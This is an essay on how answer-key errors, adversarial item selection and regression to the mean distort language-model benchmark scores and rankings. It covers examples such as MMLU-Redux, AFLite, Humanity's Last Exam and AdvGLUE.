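*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, for which experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, consulting the original sources where they could find them. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or two correct options. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including one whose key gave sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

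Gema and colleagues report large changes of rank in the five subjects they re-scored. In virology, removing the faulty questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth to a four-way tie for first among ten models. They report this as a move from 16th to first because they take the earlier rank from a leaderboard of more than 50 models. Only 43 virology questions remained, so the gap between the tied models' 93% and the next score, 91%, is one question.

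In another reported change, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. The answer key can't explain this drop, because most questions in that subject were sound. Refusals or answers in an unexpected format are more likely causes.

Vendrow and colleagues revised samples from 15 benchmarks to make a perfect score possible. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. GSM8K-Platinum covers the full GSM8K test set and, according to *SWI* (2025), corrects wrong answers and removes poorly written questions.

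Removing the 27 faulty questions from the GSM8K sample cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. A typical model had therefore contradicted the key on only about five of these questions and agreed with it on the other 22. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and most models chose the interpretation that matched the key. On the remaining 274 questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, o1 made two and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three, differences too small to rank the models.

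The estimated error rate depends heavily on the procedure. *KisMATH* (2025) reports faults in 20 of 1,000 GSM8K questions (2%), found by checking where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key, compared with 9% in Vendrow and colleagues' sample. Reviewers also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues disagreed with the MMLU-Redux team on one of the 100 questions they had in common, where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

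### Relabelling in 2026

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects and could use suggestions from models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images had more than one correct label. When they published, Volkov and colleagues were still running a second round of checking with suggestions from stronger models.

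The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points but raised the accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet, by only 0.05 points. EVA-02 remained far ahead, at 91.4% compared with GPT-5.4's 77.6%. Among the ten models, EffNetV2 fell from third to fifth and SigLIP2 rose from sixth to fourth. As in the 2020 study, models trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels gained the least from the corrections.

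Other corrections have had larger effects. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a set of office tasks rose from 49% to 57%, although the model had not changed. Corrections to answers or wording affected 8% of the tasks, and changes to the data and grading brought the total affected to about 14%. A 2024 score on the old version is not comparable with a 2026 score on the new one.

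*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 148 of 152 audited cases on three physics benchmarks to faults in the benchmark or the grading program. After the researchers excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 points. On the expert-written physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%, widening the gap between them from 0.3 to 3 points. Because excluding questions changes the test, the rise doesn't come only from fairer grading of the same answers.

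Corrections can also lower scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares 16 systems that turn questions into database queries, scoring each with the original and the corrected answers. The relative change in accuracy ranged from −7% to +31%. One system rose from 14th place to fifth, and two of the previous leaders fell. Those leaders had matched some wrong answers in the old key.

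### Checking only the disagreements

Huang and colleagues' final check reviewed only the items on which o1-mini contradicted the key. This kind of review misses errors that favour the model, where it and the key give the same wrong answer, so corrections cannot lower the model's score unless a reviewer makes a mistake.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them. Models A and B both answer 900 of the other 940 correctly. On the 60 faulty questions, each model answers 40 correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 20, but the two models agree with the key on different questions. Reviewers then check every question on which A disagrees with the key, and the reviewers make no mistakes.

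| Model | Original key | Reviewed where A disagrees | Fully corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| B | 92% | 92% | 94% |

The review corrects 40 answers and leaves 20 wrong. Model A gets credit for all 20 and model B for none, so A appears four points better although the two are equally accurate. A's new score is as far from its true accuracy as its old score was.

Using many models reduces the problem. If the reviewers had also checked B's disagreements, they would have found all 60 errors. Vendrow and colleagues review a question if even one model disagrees with the key, so they miss only the errors that every model shares. They acknowledge this limit and give the example of an ambiguous question that all the models read the same way as the key. Models with similar training data may share many such errors.

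Checking a random sample of unflagged items shows how much a review has missed. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, and 16% had label problems. Most of these images had more than one correct label, and only 3.2% had a single, clearly better label. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, the finding raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

Even a low fault rate among unflagged items can mean that many faults are missed. If a method with Land's accuracy flagged 500 of 10,000 items, 405 of the flagged items and 285 of the other 9,500 would be faulty. Reviewing only the flagged items would miss 41% of the faults.

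Using models to select labels for review also complicates an argument about contamination in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026). Models flagged doubtful labels in a test of which dictionary sense a word has, and independent experts made the final decisions, changing 211 labels. GPT-5.5 gained 190 points from the changes and lost five, which the paper takes as evidence that the model had not memorised the old labels. But if the models had memorised a wrong label, they would probably have agreed with it and not flagged it, so the 211 items are a poor place to look for memorisation. The paper suggests adding a random sample of unflagged items, which would make the test fairer.

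Wrong keys can sometimes reveal memorisation more directly. A model that has learned the subject but not the benchmark should rarely reproduce an arbitrary mistake in the key. Land found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

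Showing reviewers a model's answer may also influence them. Crowdworkers in Northcutt and colleagues' study chose the model's label as the correction 24.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for experts reviewing the same flagged ImageNet images. The experts more often decided that neither label was right. They also spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowdworkers spent five, so the difference may come from care or knowledge as well as the suggestion.

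### Questions without a single answer

Correcting a key is straightforward only if the question has one right answer. Vendrow and colleagues removed every question that didn't, including 352 of 600 questions about photographs. One of them asked whether a baby had socks on, which was impossible to tell from the picture. Removing such questions makes every remaining error clearly the model's. It also raises agreement between annotators, as AdvGLUE's voting filter did.

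Removing doubtful items makes the test narrower. People often ask ambiguous questions, and a good response may be to point out the ambiguity or ask what they meant. A test set without such questions can't measure whether a model does this. If the removed items are also harder than the rest, models will look more reliable on the test than they would be in use.

Accepting several labels, as Beyer and colleagues did, keeps more items but makes the test more lenient, because a model gets full credit for naming the car wheel in a photograph of a car. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cropped ImageNet's photographs so that each of 38,628 crops contained one labelled object and had a single right answer. But the eight models they tested scored 10 to 14 points lower on the crops than on the full photographs, probably because cropping removed helpful context.

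Another approach is to compare a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. Suppose 60% of readers say that one sentence follows from another and 40% say that it doesn't. Giving a model 0.6 points for the first answer and 0.4 for the second is simple, but the best strategy is still to choose the majority answer every time. To reward a model for recognising the disagreement, researchers can score the probabilities it gives to the answers:

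loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. If people split 60% to 40% between two answers, a model with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.67, while one that is 99% sure of the majority answer has a loss of 1.85. Both models would count as correct under an ordinary answer key.

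Using the distribution of readers' answers as the key requires many more judgements than using a single answer. If the true share choosing an answer is 60%, an estimate from five readers has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 100 readers has a standard error of about five. This method also counts careless and uninformed answers as legitimate opinions. A distribution makes sense for the tone of a film review, but most readers could be wrong about a virology question. That question needs an expert's answer, or no answer if experts can't agree on one.

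### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes an easy way to make memorised answers less useful. The method replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The new option is unrelated to the subject of the question, so a model can't choose it by association. It is also usually a wrong answer in ordinary tests, which may make a model less likely to choose it.

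*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) replaced the correct answer with a new option in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In one question, the replaced answer was "Reassurance". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions remained. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 then answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning.

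| Model | Original | Modified | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The study's text and table number the middle three models differently. The names here follow the drops in the text, which match those in Dolan's (2025) news report, *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. The study's confidence intervals also look wrong, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, as if they came from a set of 74 questions. The large drops are well beyond chance in either case. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain, because under the exact version of the study's test, a net loss of six questions is significant only if the model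 missed every modified question that it had missed in the original.

The clinician's check was clearly necessary, since it removed nearly a third of the questions. But the study mentions only one clinician, who knew the intended answer. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and removing the best option can leave another that a doctor might defend. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from biology. If "a fetus" is missing from the options, "an embryo", the previous stage of development, becomes tempting.

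Tam and colleagues found that many MMLU questions were unsuitable for this change. The average share of suitable questions ranged from 50% in the social sciences to 73% in science and mathematics. GPT-4o made most of these decisions, and people agreed with it on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so some unsuitable questions probably remained in the test. (The paper also reports a kappa of 0.82 for this sample, which is impossible because kappa is never higher than the raw agreement.)

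Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, because the medical reasoning is the same. But the modified version requires the model to reject every wrong option, while the original lets it choose the option that seems best even if it isn't sure the others are wrong. A solver that correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently, will reject all three in a four-option question only 73% of the time. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models choose by comparing options, which would explain why most of the models tested did badly after the same substitution.

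People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score was 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. That drop is within the range reported in the medical study, although the questions and subjects were different. Bedi and colleagues did not ask any doctors to answer their modified questions.

In Tam and colleagues' tests of 28 models, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. When it replaced a wrong answer instead, the models' scores stayed close to the originals, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop. The drop varied by subject, from 18% in college mathematics to 66% in business ethics. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics question and then find that it is missing, but in ethics it usually has to compare the options. In the medical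 study, the scores of the two models trained to reason at length also fell least, perhaps because these models were more likely to settle on a diagnosis or treatment before choosing an option.

A training experiment suggests that much of the problem comes from models avoiding "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of ordinary and modified questions. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%, so it had not learned much more about the subjects. It had become more likely to choose "none of the above", and its accuracy when that option was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

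The substitution tests a skill that matters in practice, since a doctor who relies on a model needs it to reject a list of bad treatments. But it doesn't separate weak medical reasoning from a poor strategy for multiple-choice tests. Researchers could separate them by also asking each question without any options, and then asking whether each remaining option is acceptable on its own. If a model names the right treatment and rejects each of the others individually, but still picks one of them from the list, the error doesn't come from a lack of medical knowledge.

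## Choosing items because a particular model fails them

The transfer filter in AdvGLUE discarded every attack that did not defeat all the adversary models. It selected items by certain models' failures and did not check whether the answer key was right. Selecting items this way can make a test unfair even if every answer in the key is correct.

Researchers can select items by a model's failures at different stages of making a test set. A search such as TextFooler's keeps an edit when it makes a model fail. A filter starts with a finished benchmark and removes the items that are easy for a model. People can also write new items while a model answers them, and submit only the ones it gets wrong.

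### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps the 200 questions that A got wrong. A scores 0% on them, while B scores 80%, the same as on the full set. If the researcher had kept B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

Real models' errors are not independent, because some questions are hard for every model and most models learn from similar text. If both models have accuracy a, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

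B's score on A's failures = a(1 − ρ)

With a = 0.8, B scores 60% if the correlation is 0.25, 40% if it is 0.5 and 8% if it is 0.9. The gap between two equally accurate models is therefore largest when the correlation between them is lowest.

A better model can also score lower than a worse one. Suppose model C answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and its 100 errors are all on questions that A also got wrong. C scores 50% on the questions A failed, compared with B's 80%, although it made half as many errors as B on the full test.

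Selecting questions that a model answers correctly has the opposite effect. If the researcher keeps the 800 questions that A answered correctly, A scores 100% and B still scores 80%. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a filter that kept a generated physics problem only if GPT-5 solved it on the first attempt, or in one of three attempts for the hardest problems. The paper warns that such problems probably favour GPT-5's model family. They are meant for training small models, not for use as a benchmark.

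### AFLite step by step

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes easy items from an existing collection. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande*, a test of common sense in which a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two names or objects. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, and other crowdworkers approved about 53,000 of them before the filtering began.

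1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the task with 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
2. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a vector.
3. A program drew 10,000 questions at random and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the vector. It did this 64 times with different draws.
4. Each classifier predicted the answers to the questions outside its own draw. A question's predictability score is the share of these predictions that were correct.
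5. The program removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they scored at least 0.75, and returned to step 3. It stopped when fewer than 500 questions qualified or fewer than 10,000 remained.

This left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 became the test set.

AFLite is supposed to remove questions that contain a shortcut to the answer. In one pair it removed, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. In a pair it kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the question is which of them has less time to get ready for school. In the climbing pair, the negative word goes with the worse climber, so a model can match the tone without understanding the situation. But a person would also connect weakness with beginners' walls. AFLite measures only how predictable the answer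 is, so it can't distinguish a question that contains a shortcut from one that is easy for good reasons.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI with three adversary models. The table shows accuracy on the full set and on the three filtered versions.

| | Full SNLI | Filtered with an older model | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
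|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on the set filtered with BERT, but by only 5.6 on the set filtered with RoBERTa. The researchers also filtered the training data, which caused part of each model's drop. Training RoBERTa on a random subset the same size as the smallest filtered set lowered its score on the full test to 88.3%, so the loss of data alone explains only about four points.

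People's scores also fell, by up to 10.3 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed genuinely easy questions, but still recommend filtered sets as "upgraded benchmarks".

### Results with 18 adversary models

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary model matters. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training items, then used those classifiers to filter a separate set of test items. They did this with each of 18 language models and evaluated all 18 on each filtered set, using copies trained separately from those used for filtering. The tasks were two sentence-pair benchmarks, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

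Stronger adversary models produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Guessing would give 33%. But on three of the four tasks, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary became stronger. A strong adversary may remove questions that it gets right and the weakest models get wrong.

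The ranking of the 18 models also changed with the adversary, even excluding the adversary's own result. On the two common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to finish higher, but their exact order varied. Almost every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own base model. No model rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

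The filter also disproportionately kept items on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI item, and on average 88.5% of them had chosen the label in the key. This fell to 81.3% for the items that remained after filtering with a small version of BERT, and to 73.2% with the strongest DeBERTa. On SNLI it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Agreement with the key was about 91% for the MNLI items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

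They also offer a more favourable explanation for the unstable rankings. If a filter leaves only very hard items, most models will be close to guessing, and small differences will change their order. Suppose a filtered set has 1,000 items and 18 models score between 35% and 45%. Adjacent models in the ranking would be about 0.6 points apart on average, while the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so much of the order would be due to chance.

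This probably explains some of the instability on MNLI and SNLI. It is a less convincing explanation for the common-sense tests, where most scores stayed well above chance. It also doesn't explain the penalty for the adversary's own base model, since random variation should raise a model's rank about as often as it lowers it.

A 2022 version of the study added a third method, in which TextFooler edited the items. Phang and colleagues again found that stronger adversary models made the tests harder and that rankings depended on the choice of adversary.

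### Questions people write to beat a model

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs that a model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. The paper reports that non-experts were remarkably creative at finding weaknesses, and presents the dataset as a challenge for future models too.

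Phang and colleagues tested their 18 models on ANLI after training them on MNLI and SNLI. In the second and third rounds, most of the models performed at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but the large version of RoBERTa scored markedly below chance. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so a lower score is a sign of how people selected the items. They saw similar results on AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions written to beat three systems. They caution that only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in these datasets, too few for a firm conclusion.

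Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with experts to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 academic questions. An exact-answer question advanced only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question advanced only if the models did worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and human reviewers chose the final set from these. When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o3-mini, the best of the eight models listed, scored 13.4%. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design".

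Phan and colleagues attribute scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and so warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, always misses 100, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. In a typical run it misses 200 questions, which are the 100 it always misses and 100 of the uncertain ones. If it answers those 200 again, it will get about 50 right, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 25% without any improvement in the model.

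Selecting by failure also concentrates questions with wrong answer keys, just as the search for word substitutions concentrated invalid edits. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. It will miss 190 of those and appear to miss all 50 with wrong keys, so about 21% of the questions it fails will have wrong keys. If the model answers 95% of the 950 correctly, the share rises to about 51%. Reviewers have to remove these questions after filtering.

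Two audits suggest that many faulty questions survived the reviews for Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole set with help from models. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

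There were probably fewer wrong answers than revisions, because the checks also covered the worked solutions. After the corrections, eight models' scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If those items account for the whole rise, they make up about a quarter of the set.

Developers still select items this way with newer models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart. The tasks belong to "worlds", each with its own business setting. The developers used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as filtering models, compared each world's average score on its 16 hardest tasks, and kept the ten worlds with the lowest averages.

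This selection is milder than keeping only the tasks a model fails, since a model can do well on some of the tasks that remain. Averaging the scores of three developers' models also spreads the disadvantage among them. But a model from a fourth developer had no influence on the selection, so if it narrowly beat the other three on this benchmark, that would be weak evidence that it is better at accounting.

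### AdvGLUE's rankings reconsidered

Wang and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa to build AdvGLUE's automatic attacks, then tested six models on the benchmark. The table shows each model's average score and rank on GLUE and AdvGLUE.

| Model | GLUE | Rank | AdvGLUE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 1 | 41.7 | 5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 2 | 60.9 | 1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 3 | 59.2 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 4 | 50.2 | 4 |
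| T5 | 90.4 | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 6 | 33.7 | 6 |

T5 was 1.1 points behind RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points ahead on AdvGLUE. Selecting items because RoBERTa fails them would produce this kind of advantage. Wang and colleagues used different random seeds to train the RoBERTa they evaluated and the one they used to select items, but Phang and colleagues' results show that separate copies of a model still share many errors.

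The scores for each type of attack complicate this explanation. T5's biggest lead by far was on the CheckList items, where it scored 69.0% compared with RoBERTa's 37.8%. Those items come from handmade templates, not from a search against RoBERTa. On edits to sentence structure, which came from automatic attacks, the two models were level. T5 may therefore have been better at some skills that AdvGLUE tests, and the scores don't show how much of its lead came from how the items were selected.

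ELECTRA's drop in score is harder to explain, because ELECTRA was not an adversary model. Wang and colleagues take its low score as evidence that the attacks transfer between different kinds of model. The score could also mean that ELECTRA happened to share more errors with BERT and RoBERTa than DeBERTa did, or that ELECTRA was less robust to edits of any kind.

ELECTRA's scores fell on all five tasks, but it did worse than RoBERTa only on the two that ask whether one sentence follows from another. On one of these, RTE, it scored 23.0%, while guessing between the two labels would give 50%. BERT and RoBERTa, the models under attack, scored 40.5% and 45.4%. Errors that ELECTRA shares with these model families are unlikely, on their own, to explain why it scored lower than they did. Reversing all its RTE answers would give 77.0%, close to DeBERTa's 79.0%, so the two labels may have been swapped,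 although the paper doesn't report this.

A fair test would apply the same attacks to ELECTRA, T5 and the other models, and compare the attacks' success rates. The existing scores show that all six models had trouble with items that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, but not which of the six was most robust.

### Selecting images by a noisy measure

Selection can also distort a test when no adversary model is involved. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original, even though the researchers had tried to make the images equally easy to recognise.

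They had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who say that a photograph shows the object in its label, which they estimated from about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching failed because these estimates were noisy. The new candidates came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and most were probably worse matches for their labels than ImageNet's photographs, which had already been selected. A high estimate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet one.

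Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time. The two groups now have identical records, but about half of the remaining fair coins will land tails on the next flip. Items picked for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

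Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple formula for the size of the effect. Suppose n workers judge each image, and the true selection frequencies in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. If the original benchmark's frequencies follow a slightly higher curve of the same kind, with parameters α + 1 and β, then the matched set is a mixture:

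share that matches the original = n / (n + α + β)

The remaining share looks like the unselected pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 71% and 40 give 91%, but no finite number gives a perfect match.

When Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. The original figures were 71% and 73%, respectively. Correcting for the difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5, and a second method reduced it to 4.6. Neither method accounts for some workers being more willing than others to accept any image, so the remaining drop may also be partly due to selection.

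Choosing items because a particular model fails them can distort the ranking of models as well as the size of the drop in accuracy. In ImageNet-V2, the selection mainly distorted the size of the drop. The noise came from people's judgements and affected all the models in much the same way, and models that did better on ImageNet still tended to do better on the new set.

Engstrom and colleagues' work suggests that both kinds of selection should use one set of measurements to choose items and another to evaluate them. If a test was filtered by model failures, the adversary model's reported score should come from a new run. This removes the effect of luck, but the model will still be at a disadvantage because the test keeps the questions it consistently gets wrong.

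### Whether such sets can serve as benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that finding items a model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Their main objection is that it rewards models for differing from the adversary (the model used to choose the items), even if they are no better. A developer could even train a model on different text from the adversary's so that it makes different mistakes, most of which would be on items the filter has removed.

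Filtering also removes items that test what the adversary already does well. If the adversary handles negation reliably, few items about negation will remain, and a later model that handles negation badly will lose few points.

Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, goes further in a talk called *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. Anyone could build a test on which a chosen person scores zero, as long as that person sometimes makes mistakes or debatable judgements, but the score would not mean that the person can't read. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are not informative about ability, and worries that people will cite low ones as evidence that language models don't work.

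This conclusion is strongest for sets made up entirely of one model's errors. AFLite removes predictable items instead of keeping only failures, and it also lowers the scores of models that were not used for filtering. Le Bras and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost 13.7 points on the set filtered with a much weaker model. A filtered set can still be hard for good reasons, but its scores depend on how much the researchers filtered and with which model, so a score of 63% cannot be interpreted without knowing both.

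Bowman doesn't object to the method for other purposes. Researchers can use it to find what kinds of mistakes a model makes, compare the robustness of a known group of models, and provide training data. Le Bras and colleagues have some evidence for its use in training. They trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI's training data and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the three types of pair in which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

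| Training data | Shared words | Shared sequence | Shared phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered third | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data made little difference on most of the other tests Phang and colleagues tried. They also cite studies in which training on items people wrote to beat a model improved performance on other adversarial sets but lowered it on ordinary data from new sources.

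### Reducing the unfairness

Using several adversary models helps only if the same selection rule applies to each of them. Suppose a researcher keeps every question that A or B got wrong in the earlier example. That gives 360 questions: 160 that only A missed, 160 that only B missed, and 40 that both missed. A and B each score 44%, so the two equal models tie. But a third model of the same ability, with independent errors, scores 80%. Keeping only the 40 questions that both missed would be worse, since A and B would score zero and the third model would still score 80%.

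Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of adversary models, or weighting items by which adversaries selected them. They point out that this costs more and wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, which appeared with every adversary they tried.

Researchers can also leave the adversary models out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues recommend not using an adversary model to measure how hard its own test is. A fair ranking would also have to leave out closely related models, but companies often don't publish enough to show which models are related. In a benchmark like APEX-Accounting, the exclusions would remove three of the models that readers most want to compare.

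Attacking each model separately treats them all alike. But each model would score about zero on the items found by attacking it, so researchers have to compare attack success rates instead of accuracy. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time against model A and 25% of the time against model B, B is more robust to that attack. Bowman and Dahl suggest a similar comparison for human attackers, using competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid items that each system fails.

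The comparison is fair only if the attacker gets the same number of attempts against every model and people check the successful edits with the same care. Otherwise, one model may look weaker because its attacker made more attempts or produced more invalid items. An attack may also suit some models better than others. TextFooler, for example, needs a model's confidence in each label, which not every developer makes available. Each new model also needs its own search and human checks, while a fixed set can be reused with little extra work.

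An easier safeguard is to report scores on both the filtered items and a random sample of the original items. If A and B both score 80% on the random sample, but A scores 0% and B scores 80% on the filtered set, readers can see that the difference appeared only after filtering.

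## Comparing models by how far their scores fall

Researchers with a derived set usually want to know which model is most robust to the edits. If the same edit lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 85% and model B's from 60% to 52%, which model ranks as more robust depends on which of the common measures they use.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the derived set | 85% | 52% | A |
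| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 13.3% | A |
| Odds ratio | 0.30 | 0.72 | B |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old. A's odds fall from 19 to 5.7, while B's fall only from 1.5 to 1.08. A's error rate triples, and B's rises by a fifth.

Each measure fits a different assumption about what an edit does. If an edit makes every model lose the same share of its correct answers, the relative drops will be equal. If it adds the same amount of difficulty on the scale that Długosz and colleagues used, the odds ratios will be equal. An odds ratio of 0.5 would take A from 95% to 90.5% but B from 60% to 42.9%, so models with mid-range accuracy lose the most points. Guessing also affects the comparison, because a model should get 25% by chance on questions with four options.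 B loses 23% of its accuracy above that level, compared with 14% for A.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 89% on the unedited problems to 41% on the most severely edited ones, while Phi-4-mini's fell from 72% to 41%. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 more points, even though both models scored the same on the most severe edits.

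Some drops follow from simple arithmetic. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) joins two multiple-choice questions and asks for the correct pair of answers. It illustrates absolute and relative drops with the example of a model that falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 points or 33.3%. But a model that gets each question right 60% of the time, independently, will get both right only 36% of the time, so a fall to 40% would not be a sign that the pairing had confused it.

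Two more measures need several versions of each item. Worst-case accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy under any of the edits. Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer to every version. Gardner and colleagues counted only correct answers as consistent, but many researchers also count wrong answers if they are the same for every version.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) uses the second definition. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and 34 models answered every version. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Four of the weakest have identical scores on all six benchmarks,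 as would happen if each always picked the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent, so its score doesn't drop when the questions are reworded.

### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies 15 edits. Six alter the words or spacing: typos, deleted common words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and runs of extra spaces. The typo edit has a 50% chance of changing each word. Three other edits pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end, and three add material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The last three are different kinds of paraphrase, written by GPT-4o.

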